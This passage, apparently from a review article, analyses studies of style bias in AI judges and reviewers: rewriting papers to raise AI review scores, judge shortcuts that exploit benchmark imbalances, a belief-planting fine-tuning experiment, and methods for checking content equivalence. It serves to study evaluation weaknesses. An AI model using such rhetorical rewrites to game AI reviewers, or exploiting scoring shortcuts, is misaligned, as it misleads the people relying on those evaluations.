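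In Ji and colleagues' study, versions moved in the rankings by an average of 1.9 places for changes of rhetoric or framing, 2.9 for changes of substance or logic, and 3.7 for mixed changes. The study doesn't define the ranking, and a move of two places would be considerable among 15 versions of one idea but tiny among 600 ideas. It also doesn't report the SBI for each style.

Another analysis ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the plain-style ranking. The share of places that changed was 4.6% in the top 5 and 15.9%, or about five ideas, in the top 30. Some of these changes could be noise, because ideas near the cut-off can trade places when their scores move slightly.

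The figures for individual judges are also less precise than they look. The printed standard errors for the SRR and AWR equal p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a rate p based on 100 comparisons. The standard error is the square root of that variance, so for a rate of 0.50 it is 0.05 instead of 0.0025, a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

The low rates might also reflect the choice of judges, which included models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters. But stronger models also have trouble judging research proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 frontier models on 1,099 machine learning proposals with soundness ratings from expert reviewers and found that the models were generally too optimistic.

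### Telling the judge about the style

Ji and colleagues then tested whether judges do better when given a description of the style. Their SciStyleExtractor, a separate model, reads each idea and writes a note for the judge that names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and gives an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate wording. The judge receives no further training.

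To train the extractor, the researchers gave one copy of a judge the ideal note and another copy the extractor's note. They then adjusted the extractor to bring the second copy's scores closer to the first's. They also tried a simple instruction to consider the influence of style, and notes from a strong language model without this training. These are the averages for the four general-purpose judges:

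| Help for the judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a strong model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The instruction alone made little difference. The extractor greatly improved the SRR and AWR, by far more than sampling error would explain, but its effect on the SBI depended on the judge:

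| Judge | SBI without and with notes | SRR without and with notes | AWR without and with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.14, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.88 | 0.57, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.63, 0.83 |

The SBI fell for two judges and rose for the other two. Without Llama, the average would have risen from 0.43 to 0.46. The extractor therefore seems to help judges recognise weak ideas more than it helps them ignore style.

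Some of that help may come from notes that reveal which idea is weaker. The benchmark includes "hollow" and "flawed" versions of ideas, and if the extractor uses these labels as styles, the judge could give the right scores without finding the problem itself. Ji and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the extractor on different ideas from those used to train it, so it may have learned to recognise particular rewrites.

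Another weakness of the AWR is that a judge can get a perfect rate by marking down all persuasive language, since the persuasive idea is always the weaker one. Qwen3.5-4B may have done this when it received notes from the strong model. Its AWR rose to 1.00, but its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its SBI doubled to 1.28. Pairs in which the stronger idea has the persuasive language would expose this shortcut, and the benchmark's existing material could supply them by matching the verbose enriched version against the flawed one.

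In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits from a simple warning, but their test had the same imbalance. They added invented citations only to wrong answers, so a judge could have scored 100% by always rejecting the answer with citations. A warning about such appeals to authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and a smaller Gemma model's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

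Yin and colleagues also had judges criticise their own verdicts and then reconsider them. On the pairs with invented citations, this raised Claude's accuracy to 84.4%, both when the instructions named the bias and when they described seven possible biases without saying which one applied. Accuracy was 80.8% when the instructions mentioned no specific bias.

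## Whole papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Unlike reviewers of a research proposal, reviewers of a finished paper can check its claims against its methods and results. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers still change their scores when a paper's rhetoric changes but its research does not. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers already use language models both to revise papers and to help review them, so rhetoric written by one model can influence another model's review.

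The researchers took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human review scores, and removed the authors' names. Two AI agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper in full, including the captions. Each rewrite changed one of six features in one of two directions, which produced 2,880 rewritten papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then reviewed the originals and the rewrites, using a standard prompt and a strict one.

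These invented examples show the six features for a paper about finding mislabelled photos:

| Feature | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | "Our method beats its best rival on all three collections, by up to 4 points." | "Accuracy was 1 to 4 points above the best rival on the three collections." |
| Novelty stance | "We show that our method finds errors that others miss." | "Our results suggest that our method may find errors that others miss." |
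| Scope | "The method finds errors in photo collections." | "The method finds errors in the three photo collections we tested." |
| Contribution structure | "Our main contribution is a new test for labelling errors." | "We then check each label with a new test." |
| Technical register | "The procedure iterates until the error rate converges." | "We repeat the steps until the error rate stops changing." |
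| Vocabulary and syntax | "The method attains superior accuracy." | "The method is more accurate." |

### Opposing directions

Suppose that rewriting by itself changes a paper's score by r, that the positive direction adds a, and that the negative direction takes away b:

Positive change = r + a

Negative change = r − b

Positive change − negative change = a + b

The effect of rewriting cancels out in the last line, so the difference between the two versions measures only the effect of direction. This serves the same purpose as a paraphrase control.

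Under the standard prompt, Sonnet 5 gave the original papers an average score of 5.20. GPT-5.5's more assertive versions averaged 5.05, and its more cautious versions averaged 4.73. Sonnet 5 tended to mark down rewritten papers in either direction, but it scored the assertive versions 0.32 points higher than the cautious ones. Comparing the assertive versions only with the originals would make assertiveness look slightly harmful.

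Like RATE, the method can't remove side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite, such as extra clarity in the assertive versions.

### Which features changed the scores

The reviewers could give an overall score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The first two columns of numbers below show the average change from the original, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts. A score of 6 or more counts as a weak accept.

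| Feature | Positive | Negative | Contrast | Papers where the positive version scored higher (of 120) | Contrast in weak accepts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 | 116 | 13.0 |
| Novelty stance | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 | 117 | 12.0 |
| Scope | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 | 113 | 9.0 |
| Contribution structure | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 | 79 | 1.3 |
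| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 | 62 | −0.8 |

The first three features had much larger effects than the others, and these effects appeared in nearly all the papers. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues describe the effects of novelty and scope as mainly penalties, because the cautious and narrow versions lost more points than the assertive and broad versions gained. That interpretation depends on rewriting itself having little effect on scores. If rewriting alone lowered a paper's score by 0.083 points, assertiveness and caution would have equal effects of 0.27 points in opposite directions. The vocabulary results support their interpretation, since both vocabulary versions scored about the same as the originals.

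Most evaluations used a single review, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini review the same papers three times to check the noise. Replacing a single review with the average of the three changed the six contrasts by 0.025 points on average and by 0.044 at most. Two separate reviews would differ more, by about 1.7 times as much if their errors are independent, because the average of three includes the single review. Noise of this size could easily explain the vocabulary result but not the top three results.

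Individual verdicts are much less stable than these averages. Under the standard prompt, simpler vocabulary moved 63 evaluations up across the weak-accept line and 59 down, about 10% of the total. Favourable evidence framing moved 94 up and 49 down, about 12%, so its changes were mostly upward. Because both kinds of rewrite also moved many verdicts down, an author who rewrites a single paper can't count on a better score.

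### Differences between reviewers and rewriters

The reviewers generally agreed on which rewrites were better, but not on whether they were better than the originals. Across all 12 kinds of rewrite, Sonnet 5's scores fell by about 0.2 points on average under both prompts, while GPT-5.5's rose by 0.07 under the standard prompt and 0.12 under the strict one. GPT-5.5 did not favour its own prose, since under the standard prompt it raised its scores slightly more for Opus 4.8's rewrites than for its own.

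The choice of rewriter mattered more when the researchers combined all six positive changes in one rewrite. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites gained 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. GPT-5.5's combined rewrites gained only 0.02 and 0.05, less than its six separate positive rewrites gained on average.

Repeating the combined rewrite helped Opus 4.8 further, mostly in the second round. Under the strict prompt, the share of evaluations at or above a weak accept was 31.5% for the originals, 42.9% after one round, 47.4% after two and 48.4% after three. Giving the rewriter a review of its first draft before the second round worked no better, on average, than a second round without feedback.

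### A strict prompt does not remove the effect

Under the strict prompt, AI reviewers had to start from a score of 3, raise it only for concrete evidence, and not reward "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without support. The average score for rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, close to the human reviewers' average of 4.78 for the original papers.

To test whether the reviewers also became less sensitive to rhetoric, Li and colleagues compared the average change across all 12 kinds of rewrite. It was +0.003 under the standard prompt and +0.020 under the strict one. But this average says little about sensitivity, because gains from positive versions cancel losses from negative ones. It could stay near zero even if every gain and loss doubled. The contrasts, calculated from the averages for each prompt, are more informative:

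| Feature | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.464 | 0.718 |
| Novelty stance | 0.472 | 0.608 |
| Scope | 0.419 | 0.432 |
| Contribution structure | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| Technical register | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | 0.039 | −0.017 |

Under the strict prompt, none of the large effects shrank, and the effect of evidence framing grew by more than half. This doesn't prove that strict reviewers are easier to sway, because the standard prompt left some reviewers little room to raise their scores. Gemini gave 104 of the 120 original papers an 8 under the standard prompt, and the only higher score is 10. Under the strict prompt, it gave only 49 of them an 8, and its contrast for GPT-5.5's evidence framing grew from 0.30 to 1.11.

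An independent experiment also found that the effect persists when the prompt changes. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers to sound more or less confident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the confident versions in a subset of 126 papers, both with the usual prompt and with two shorter ones. The shorter prompts left out guidance such as the review criteria, and neither warned against rewarding confidence.

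### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

Li and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to raise an AI reviewer's low scores and reduce its high ones. Under the standard prompt, favourable evidence framing added 1.05 points to papers that originally scored 3 or below and took 0.19 points from those that originally scored 8 or above.

Regression to the mean can produce this pattern even if rhetoric has no effect, just as it could have improved Gemini's scores for the student solutions it had misjudged. If a reviewer gives each paper a 3 or a 5 at random, papers that first get a 3 will gain a point on average at a second reading, and those that first get a 5 will lose one.

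The limits of the scale add to this effect, because a paper with a very low score can hardly fall and one with a very high score can hardly rise. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, and three other results suggest that these account for much of the pattern:

- Rewrites that made no difference overall show it too. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5's simpler vocabulary added 0.73 points to the lowest-scoring papers and took 0.40 from the highest-scoring ones.
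- Negative rewrites also raised low scores. Less favourable evidence framing by GPT-5.5 added 0.67 points to the lowest-scoring papers.
- The pattern is much weaker when the papers are sorted by human scores, which don't depend on the AI reviewer's luck. The combined rewrites added 0.28 points to the papers that people rated lowest and 0.10 to those they rated 6 to 7. Sorted by the AI reviewer's own score, the change ranged from +1.42 to −0.88.

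A cleaner test would use one review of the original to sort the papers and another as the baseline for measuring the change. The repeated reviews by GPT-5 mini could supply both. Comparing the positive and negative versions largely avoids the problem, because both have the same original score.

### What the rewriters had to preserve

An automatic checker compared each rewrite's citations, cross-references, equations, code, algorithms, links to graphics and bibliography with the original's. If a rewriter broke any of these and didn't repair it, the researchers discarded the paper.

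None of these checks tests whether a sentence kept its meaning. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the methods, results and claims, but deliberately did not require each sentence to keep its meaning, because they wanted to allow broad changes of presentation. They report no human comparison of the rewrites with the originals. Their list of protected items also omits numbers in the text and tables, so a rewriter could have altered a result or dropped a qualification without failing the check.

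The instructions required some changes of substance. The cautious versions had to use "softer claim verbs", and the broad ones had to expand narrow phrasing where the evidence allowed it. Changing "may find" to "finds" strengthens a claim, and changing three photo collections to photo collections in general broadens it. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a framework for detecting exaggeration in papers, treats such differences as a matter for reviewers and scores a claim by how far its wording exceeds the evidence.

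The largest effects could be responses to changed claims. Novelty stance and scope, which alter the strength or range of claims, had contrasts of 0.54 and 0.43. Vocabulary, which should not change claims, had a contrast of 0.01, and technical register had a contrast of 0.11.

Evidence framing had the largest contrast, though it need not change any claim. Its two instructions differed in emphasis, but the positive one also asked the rewriter to clarify which methods, measure and data set each comparison involved. This information helps a reviewer judge the results, so part of the gain may be a fair reward for clarity.

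### Whether the reviewers responded fairly

Li and colleagues could answer that the research is the same in every version, so its score for scientific merit should stay the same. Their instructions allowed stronger or broader wording only where the paper's evidence supported it, and the reviewer could read that evidence. Li and colleagues also warn that AI reviewers may penalise authors for appropriate caution.

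The reviewers' other scores help to test these explanations. Each review rated soundness and contribution from 1 to 4. A narrower or more tentative claim may contribute less, but it also needs less evidence, so a fair reviewer might lower the score for contribution but should not lower the score for soundness. These are the average changes under the strict prompt:

| Feature | Soundness, positive | Soundness, negative | Contribution, positive | Contribution, negative |
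|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.163 | −0.071 | +0.158 | −0.134 |
| Novelty stance | +0.111 | −0.089 | +0.114 | −0.146 |
| Scope | +0.081 | +0.005 | +0.053 | −0.134 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.030 | +0.043 | +0.043 | +0.022 |

The narrower versions fit the fair explanation, since they lost points for contribution but not for soundness. The cautious versions don't, because their soundness scores fell even though the same evidence had to support only weaker claims. The assertive versions gained on soundness, when a careful reviewer would have left that score alone or lowered it. The changed claims can explain some of the lower contribution scores, but they make the soundness results harder to defend.

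As in EMBER, the hedges did not indicate quality, because they came from a rewriter following instructions. As AI rewriting becomes common, a paper's wording will become a less reliable sign of what its authors think of their results.

AI reviewers may also rely on wording because they check the evidence poorly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that models reviewing papers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

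### Hedges and confident words

Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied caution more closely by changing how confident the papers sounded. They also had Opus 5 rewrite each paper in English typical of native or non-native speakers, without adding grammatical errors. Six models reviewed all the versions.

Every reviewer preferred the confident versions to the hedged ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, scoring the confident version higher 1.3 times as often as the hedged one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest, at 7 times as often. Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and the reverse was true for 2.8%. The native and non-native versions received nearly the same scores, and no reviewer significantly preferred either.

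This result matches the small effect of vocabulary in Li and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers told reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. So GPT-5.5 could detect the difference in wording, but the difference didn't affect its overall scores without that instruction.

The hedged rewrites departed much further from the original papers than the confident rewrites did. The originals averaged 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the originals. Two scored the confident versions higher than the originals, and two scored them lower. Heavy hedging may hurt a paper's scores more than sounding more certain helps them.

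The researchers checked content with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency on which 1 is the best score. The confident versions averaged 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing hedges and confident words from the comparison raised the hedged versions' average to 0.935, so those words accounted for most of the difference.

They also print rewrites of passages from their own paper, which contain small changes of substance:

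| Version | Original | Rewrite | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Papers in different styles "also differ" in quality | They "invariably differ" | The claim: it now has no exceptions |
| Confident | A rewrite "should preserve" the content | It "preserves" the content | The claim: a requirement becomes a fact |
| Hedged | "while preserving" the content | "while seeking to preserve" it | The claim: a result becomes an aim |
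| Hedged | Acceptance decisions "are largely balanced" | They "appear to be largely balanced" | The claim: a count becomes an impression |

In a further test, the researchers used word lists and simple rules to edit only the hedges and confident words. Adding hedges to the confident versions, from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested. Removing the confident words that the rewriter had added significantly changed only Sonnet 4.6's scores. The penalty for hedges therefore doesn't depend on the other changes in a full rewrite, though each hedge can still weaken a claim.

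Adding confident words to the hedged versions lowered all three reviewers' scores again. One possible reason is that mixing hedges and confident words can make a sentence contradict itself, as in "this clearly may improve accuracy", which a reviewer could fairly mark down as unclear.

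## How content equivalence is checked and where style and substance stay mixed

Researchers have used five main methods to check whether two versions of a text make the same claims:

| Check | Example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the text identical around an inserted phrase | EMBER's phrases of certainty and doubt | The researchers edited 2–4% of the results |
| Compare protected elements automatically | Li and colleagues' rewritten papers | They discarded papers with damage that the rewriter didn't repair |
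| Score similarity or entailment with a model | Macharla Vasu and colleagues' rewritten papers | 0.965 out of 1 for confident versions, 0.895 for hedged ones |
| Have people rate the pairs | Ji and colleagues' research ideas | Same substance in 93.1% of pairs |
| Read a sample | Reber and colleagues' double rewrites | No rate, and a judgement they call subjective |

We can't compare these figures directly, because each check misses different changes.

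### What each check misses

Take an invented sentence about school hours: "After two counties moved the first bell to 8:30, crashes among teenage drivers fell by 12%." Here are six ways to edit it:

| Edit | What the edit changes | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| "apparently fell by 12%" | The claim: a fact becomes an impression | Identical text, protected elements |
| "fell by 12%, probably because students slept more" | The reasoning: it gains an explanation | Identical text, protected elements |
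| "Moving the first bell to 8:30 in two counties cut crashes among teenage drivers by 12%" | The claim: a sequence becomes a cause | Protected elements, similarity |
| "rose by 12%" | The claim: it reverses | Protected elements, similarity |
| "fell" | The evidence: the drop loses its size | Similarity, entailment in one direction |
| "Crashes among teenage drivers fell by 12% after two counties moved the first bell to 8:30" | Presentation only | None, but the identical-text check would reject it |

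A rewrite that only inserts words keeps everything in the original text, but the new words can still weaken a claim or add a reason. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, a language model was told to keep the facts unchanged while it inserted exactly one word from a list into claims from scientific papers. It put "approximately" in front of 46.6% in one claim and changed "consistent improvement" to "seemingly consistent improvement" in another.

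An automatic comparison of protected elements, such as numbers, citations and equations, would catch the missing 12% but not the change from "fell" to "rose", because both versions contain the same numbers. Rules can also cover wording, and the same paper uses one that flags any rewrite that adds a hedge within two words before a number, unit or comparison. It flagged 26.3% of rewrites in a cautious tone and 22.9% of single cautious insertions. People who read samples of the unflagged rewrites still reported a changed meaning in 21.9% of their judgements for the cautious tone and 15.5% for the single insertions.

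A similarity model represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. "Fell" and "rose" occur in similar contexts, so swapping them may hardly lower the score. An entailment model instead estimates whether one text follows from another, and researchers have to run it in both directions. "Crashes fell" follows from "crashes fell by 12%", but not the reverse, so testing only whether the rewrite follows from the original would not detect that the 12% was dropped. An average score for a whole paper can also hide one altered result among hundreds of faithful sentences.

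Measuring more features doesn't show that two texts have the same content if none of the measures compares their claims. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) used 57 measures to study what language models change when they improve arguments. Their measures of meaning include sentiment, coherence and discourse structure. They conclude that the models don't change the meaning, but their own reading of the texts casts doubt on this, because a Llama model sometimes invented extra references when the original cited some, which adds false evidence.

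Reading a sample of rewrites can reveal such unexpected changes, but a small sample often contains none of them. Huber and Niklaus read ten rewrites from each data set. If a model invents a reference in 5% of its rewrites, ten randomly chosen rewrites will contain no invented references about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### How far people agree about meaning

Human ratings are the usual standard for the other checks, so disagreement between raters limits all of them. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four of the paper's authors judged whether rewritten claims kept their meaning. They saw each claim beside its original, with the changed words highlighted, but didn't know which kind of rewrite it was. They made 391 judgements about 282 claims:

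| Rewrite | Meaning preserved (% of judgements) |
|---|---|
| One decorative word, such as "notably" | 90.0 |
| One cautious word, such as "seemingly" | 84.5 |
| A cautious tone throughout | 78.1 |
| Wording meant to impress reviewers | 74.5 |

Two people judged 109 of the claims, and they gave the same answer for 78.9% of these. Fleiss' kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

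The annotators accepted the rewrite in 83% of these judgements. Two people who accepted rewrites at random at that rate would agree 71.8% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), so kappa is only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided answers, sets chance agreement at 28.2% (2 × 0.83 × 0.17) and gives a score of 0.71 for the same judgements.

The published percentages imply that both annotators accepted 79 of the 109 rewrites, only one objected to 23, and both objected to seven. Both found changes of meaning uncommon, but they agreed on only seven of the 30 rewrites that either of them objected to.

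The choice of annotators also matters. One annotator found a changed meaning in 4.7% of judgements and another in 32.7%, so a researcher relying on only one of them would have reported that either 95% or 67% of rewrites were faithful. Some of the gap may come from the claims each person judged. Still, a figure such as Ji and colleagues' 93.1% depends partly on who the raters were.

The annotators had a good test for hard cases, which was whether any evidence could support one version but not the other. By this test, "approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better", since a result of 21% might support only the vaguer claim. But the guidelines count "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim. A method that wins nine comparisons out of ten doesn't win consistently, though someone could argue that it is better overall. Annotators would therefore reach different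 answers depending on whether they followed the test or the example.

Researchers can learn how much disagreements matter without settling them all by repeating the analysis with only the rewrites nobody objected to and seeing whether the effect shrinks. The paper reports a similar check using its automatic rule. For one model, a cautious tone raised the estimated probability that true claims were supported. The increase was 0.062 across all rewrites and 0.055 across those the rule didn't flag. Most of the effect therefore remained without the flagged rewrites, but it could still depend on changes of meaning that the rule missed.

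### Text as a treatment

Political scientists have studied the same problem in survey experiments. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call an attribute of a text a latent treatment because a researcher can change it only by changing the words. They write a reader's response as Y(Z, B), where Z is the attribute under study and B is the text's other features that might affect the response. Comparing responses to texts with and without the attribute gives its average effect if the features in B are equally common in both groups of texts or don't affect the response.

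Their example is about whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout. These are the invented turnout rates:

| | About policy | Not about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 50% | 40% |
| Negative | 39% | 35% |

Being negative lowers turnout by 11 points for advertisements about policy and by 5 points for advertisements about other things. Half of all the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the non-negative ones. Average turnout is therefore 36% for negative advertisements and 46.7% for non-negative ones. This difference of −10.7 points overstates the average effect, even if the experiment assigns advertisements to people at random.

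Fong and Grimmer also require overlap, meaning that every combination of other features can occur both with and without the attribute. Without overlap, better rewriting can't isolate the attribute's effect. A long text can contain the same reasons as a short one, so researchers can vary length alone. But changing "may reduce" to "reduces" necessarily strengthens the claim. When a feature always accompanies the attribute, researchers can treat the two as one combined treatment, but then they can't tell which one influenced the judge.

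When an experiment uses only one text per condition, the effect may also depend on the rest of that text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 political science articles that used text as a treatment. Their percentages imply that 47 used a single text per condition, and that in 29 another feature could have changed along with the one under study. The 1978 courtroom experiment had the same limitation because it used one witness's testimony.

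Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of a text. They wrote 100 versions of a reminder of America's legal commitments to Hong Kong, and combined them with varied arguments on other subjects, to test whether the reminder increased support for protesters there. It raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in 2019 and 2.7 in 2020. Many of the versions mentioned dates, which might have contributed to the effect by making a commitment seem more serious. Because other versions had no dates, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for this without a new experiment, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

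Another approach is to have a language model represent the rest of the text and then adjust for that representation. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, found that this can fail because the representation also encodes the attribute being studied. After adjustment, few texts with the attribute are comparable to texts without it. In their simulations, some methods based on simple word counts came closer to the true effect. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use language models to produce the texts themselves, but Tierney and colleagues object that this relies on an untestable assumption about the model's representation.

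Even when two texts match perfectly, readers may infer different things from them. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) reports that in survey experiments about war, calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Telling people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't prevent this. Stating the background facts helped, but only for those facts and closely related ones.

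Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask readers about things that the treatment shouldn't affect. A rewriting experiment could use the same idea to check content. After reading one version of the school argument, judges could say how many counties changed their hours and how far crashes fell. If the answers differ between versions, the rewrite has changed what readers take from the text, even if annotators consider the versions equivalent.

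### Hedges change the claim

Tierney and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it is to change confidence alone. They had people write arguments about gun control, climate change and immigration, and had other people edit them to be more or less intellectually humble while keeping everything else the same. About 1,400 readers rated 1,830 texts. Readers found the humble versions less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive. The paper prints one edit as an example of a successful rewrite:

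| Original | Humble version | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control "needs to be passed immediately" | It "should be passed soon" | The conclusion: it loses its urgency |
| Guns "are weapons of murder" | They "can be weapons of murder" | The claim: a fact becomes a possibility |
| They "need to be controlled" | "it would be better if they were controlled" | The conclusion: a necessity becomes a preference |
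| (nothing) | "I'm no expert" | The speaker's authority: it now has a limit |

Readers who found the humble version less persuasive may simply have noticed that it makes a weaker claim. That version may also have been less informative, since "can be" rules out fewer possibilities than "are".

Weakening a claim can also make judges more likely to accept it. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, 11 models judged whether a table or figure supported a claim. Rewriting the claims in a cautious tone raised every model's probability of answering yes, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the original claim and by 2 to 9 points when it didn't. Few verdicts changed, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Part of this shift is reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is compatible with more results than "30%". AI reviewers of whole papers instead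 lowered their scores in response to hedges. The effect of caution therefore depends partly on whether judges are asked if a claim is true or if the work is impressive.

### Length adds reasons

Rewriters often change length and content together. In Huber and Niklaus's experiment, models lengthened very short arguments by about 40%, apparently adding detail, and these texts gained an average of one sentence classified as a claim. Student essays became 5–37% shorter and lost 2.5 to 8.9 sentences classified as premises. A judge who prefers the longer version of either type of text may be responding to the extra reasons.

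The counts exaggerate the loss because the models often merged sentences, and the classifier, which is right about 77% of the time, gives each sentence only one label. If "Teenagers need more sleep" and "Early classes shorten their nights" become one sentence, the premise count falls from two to one, though both reasons remain. Counting reasons instead of sentences would avoid this error.

Fixing the length of a rewrite can also change its substance. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* kept every rewritten abstract within 15 words of the original's length. That prevents the visionary version from winning by being longer, but the writer may have to cut a result or a limitation to make room for the visionary statements.

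### Emphasis changes which evidence judges notice

Two texts can make the same claims and still draw a judge's attention to different evidence. Huber and Niklaus found that Llama often added a heading above each paragraph that stated the paragraph's claim. Comparing the claims in the two versions would show no difference, but a hurried reader might notice a point in the version with headings that they would have missed in the plain one. A resulting change in judgement is hard to classify as bias, because the judgement that missed the point may have been the worse one.

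Changing the emphasis of a text can also change what it includes. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* defines a stronger style as one that generalises a method's uses and stresses its importance, and a weaker style as one that stresses its limits and uncertainties. An abstract that stresses benefits can be faithful to the paper in every sentence but omit a limitation that should have lowered its score. A check for false statements would miss this, so researchers also need to check what each version omits.

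Researchers can measure the effect of emphasis by having judges list the evidence behind their verdicts. If judges rely on the same evidence in both versions but score one higher, the presentation may have affected how they weighed that evidence. If they rely on different evidence, the rewrite changed what they noticed.

### Rewriters add their own habits

Every rewriter has habits that can affect the judge's verdict. In Huber and Niklaus's experiment, Llama used longer words, merged sentences and sometimes introduced bullet points. The models also made the English arguments more negative on average. Paraphrase controls and double rewrites cancel the effects of only some of these habits.

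Using several rewriters shows which results depend on how one model rewrites. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* repeated part of its experiment with Gemma-4-31B instead of gpt-oss-120b. The effect of a cautious tone was nearly the same, but the effect of wording meant to impress reviewers was less stable. That wording lowered one model's estimated probability that false claims were supported by 0.021 with gpt-oss-120b, but by only 0.003 with Gemma, a drop that could easily be chance.

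Tierney and colleagues used human editors, so no single writer's habits shaped all the edits. But people can misunderstand instructions, and when readers rated the texts for humility, some edits had changed it in the wrong direction.

### Judges who score the claim when told to score the rhetoric

The opposite experiment keeps the style fixed and changes the claim. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, had 15 language models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Some arguments were pairs of single sentences that differed by one word. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, while "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither gives a reason to believe its claim.

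It may be reasonable to rate a true statement as more persuasive, since informed readers are more likely to accept it. Zahraei and colleagues therefore tried four sets of instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to separate rhetoric from agreement made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. The largest average gap was 3.4 points. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the model wrote that the sentence lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

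To test whether belief itself caused the gap, the researchers trained a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. After training, the score the model gave to "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the scores it gave to some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. On average, though, scores rose only about 1.2 points for positive statements and fell only about 1.1 points for the stronger negative arguments. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect.

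Because Anvik doesn't exist, the new scores can't reflect better knowledge of the world. The model could still be rewarding whatever it believes is true, since the training documents were its only information about him. The experiment therefore shows that a model's beliefs can cause it to misjudge rhetoric, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

The same bias appeared when models scored debates. Both speeches had the same structure, but the five models with published results scored the true side 0.36 to 2.22 points higher on claims about harmful stereotypes. A judge deciding who is correct should prefer the true side, but supervisors need debate most for questions the judge can't already answer. If the judge holds a false belief, the same bias will lead it to favour the wrong side. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem, that models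 graded answers unreliably when the reference answer they were given conflicted with their existing beliefs.

Rewriting experiments need strict content checks even for tiny edits. If changing one word can move a score by five points because the judge agrees with the new claim, a few careless changes could produce a large apparent effect of style. The judge's beliefs can also hide a real effect of style, because a claim it rejects may score 1 in any style. Researchers should therefore test each style on claims the judge accepts, rejects and has no opinion about.

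### What a judge may use and what an arguer can fake

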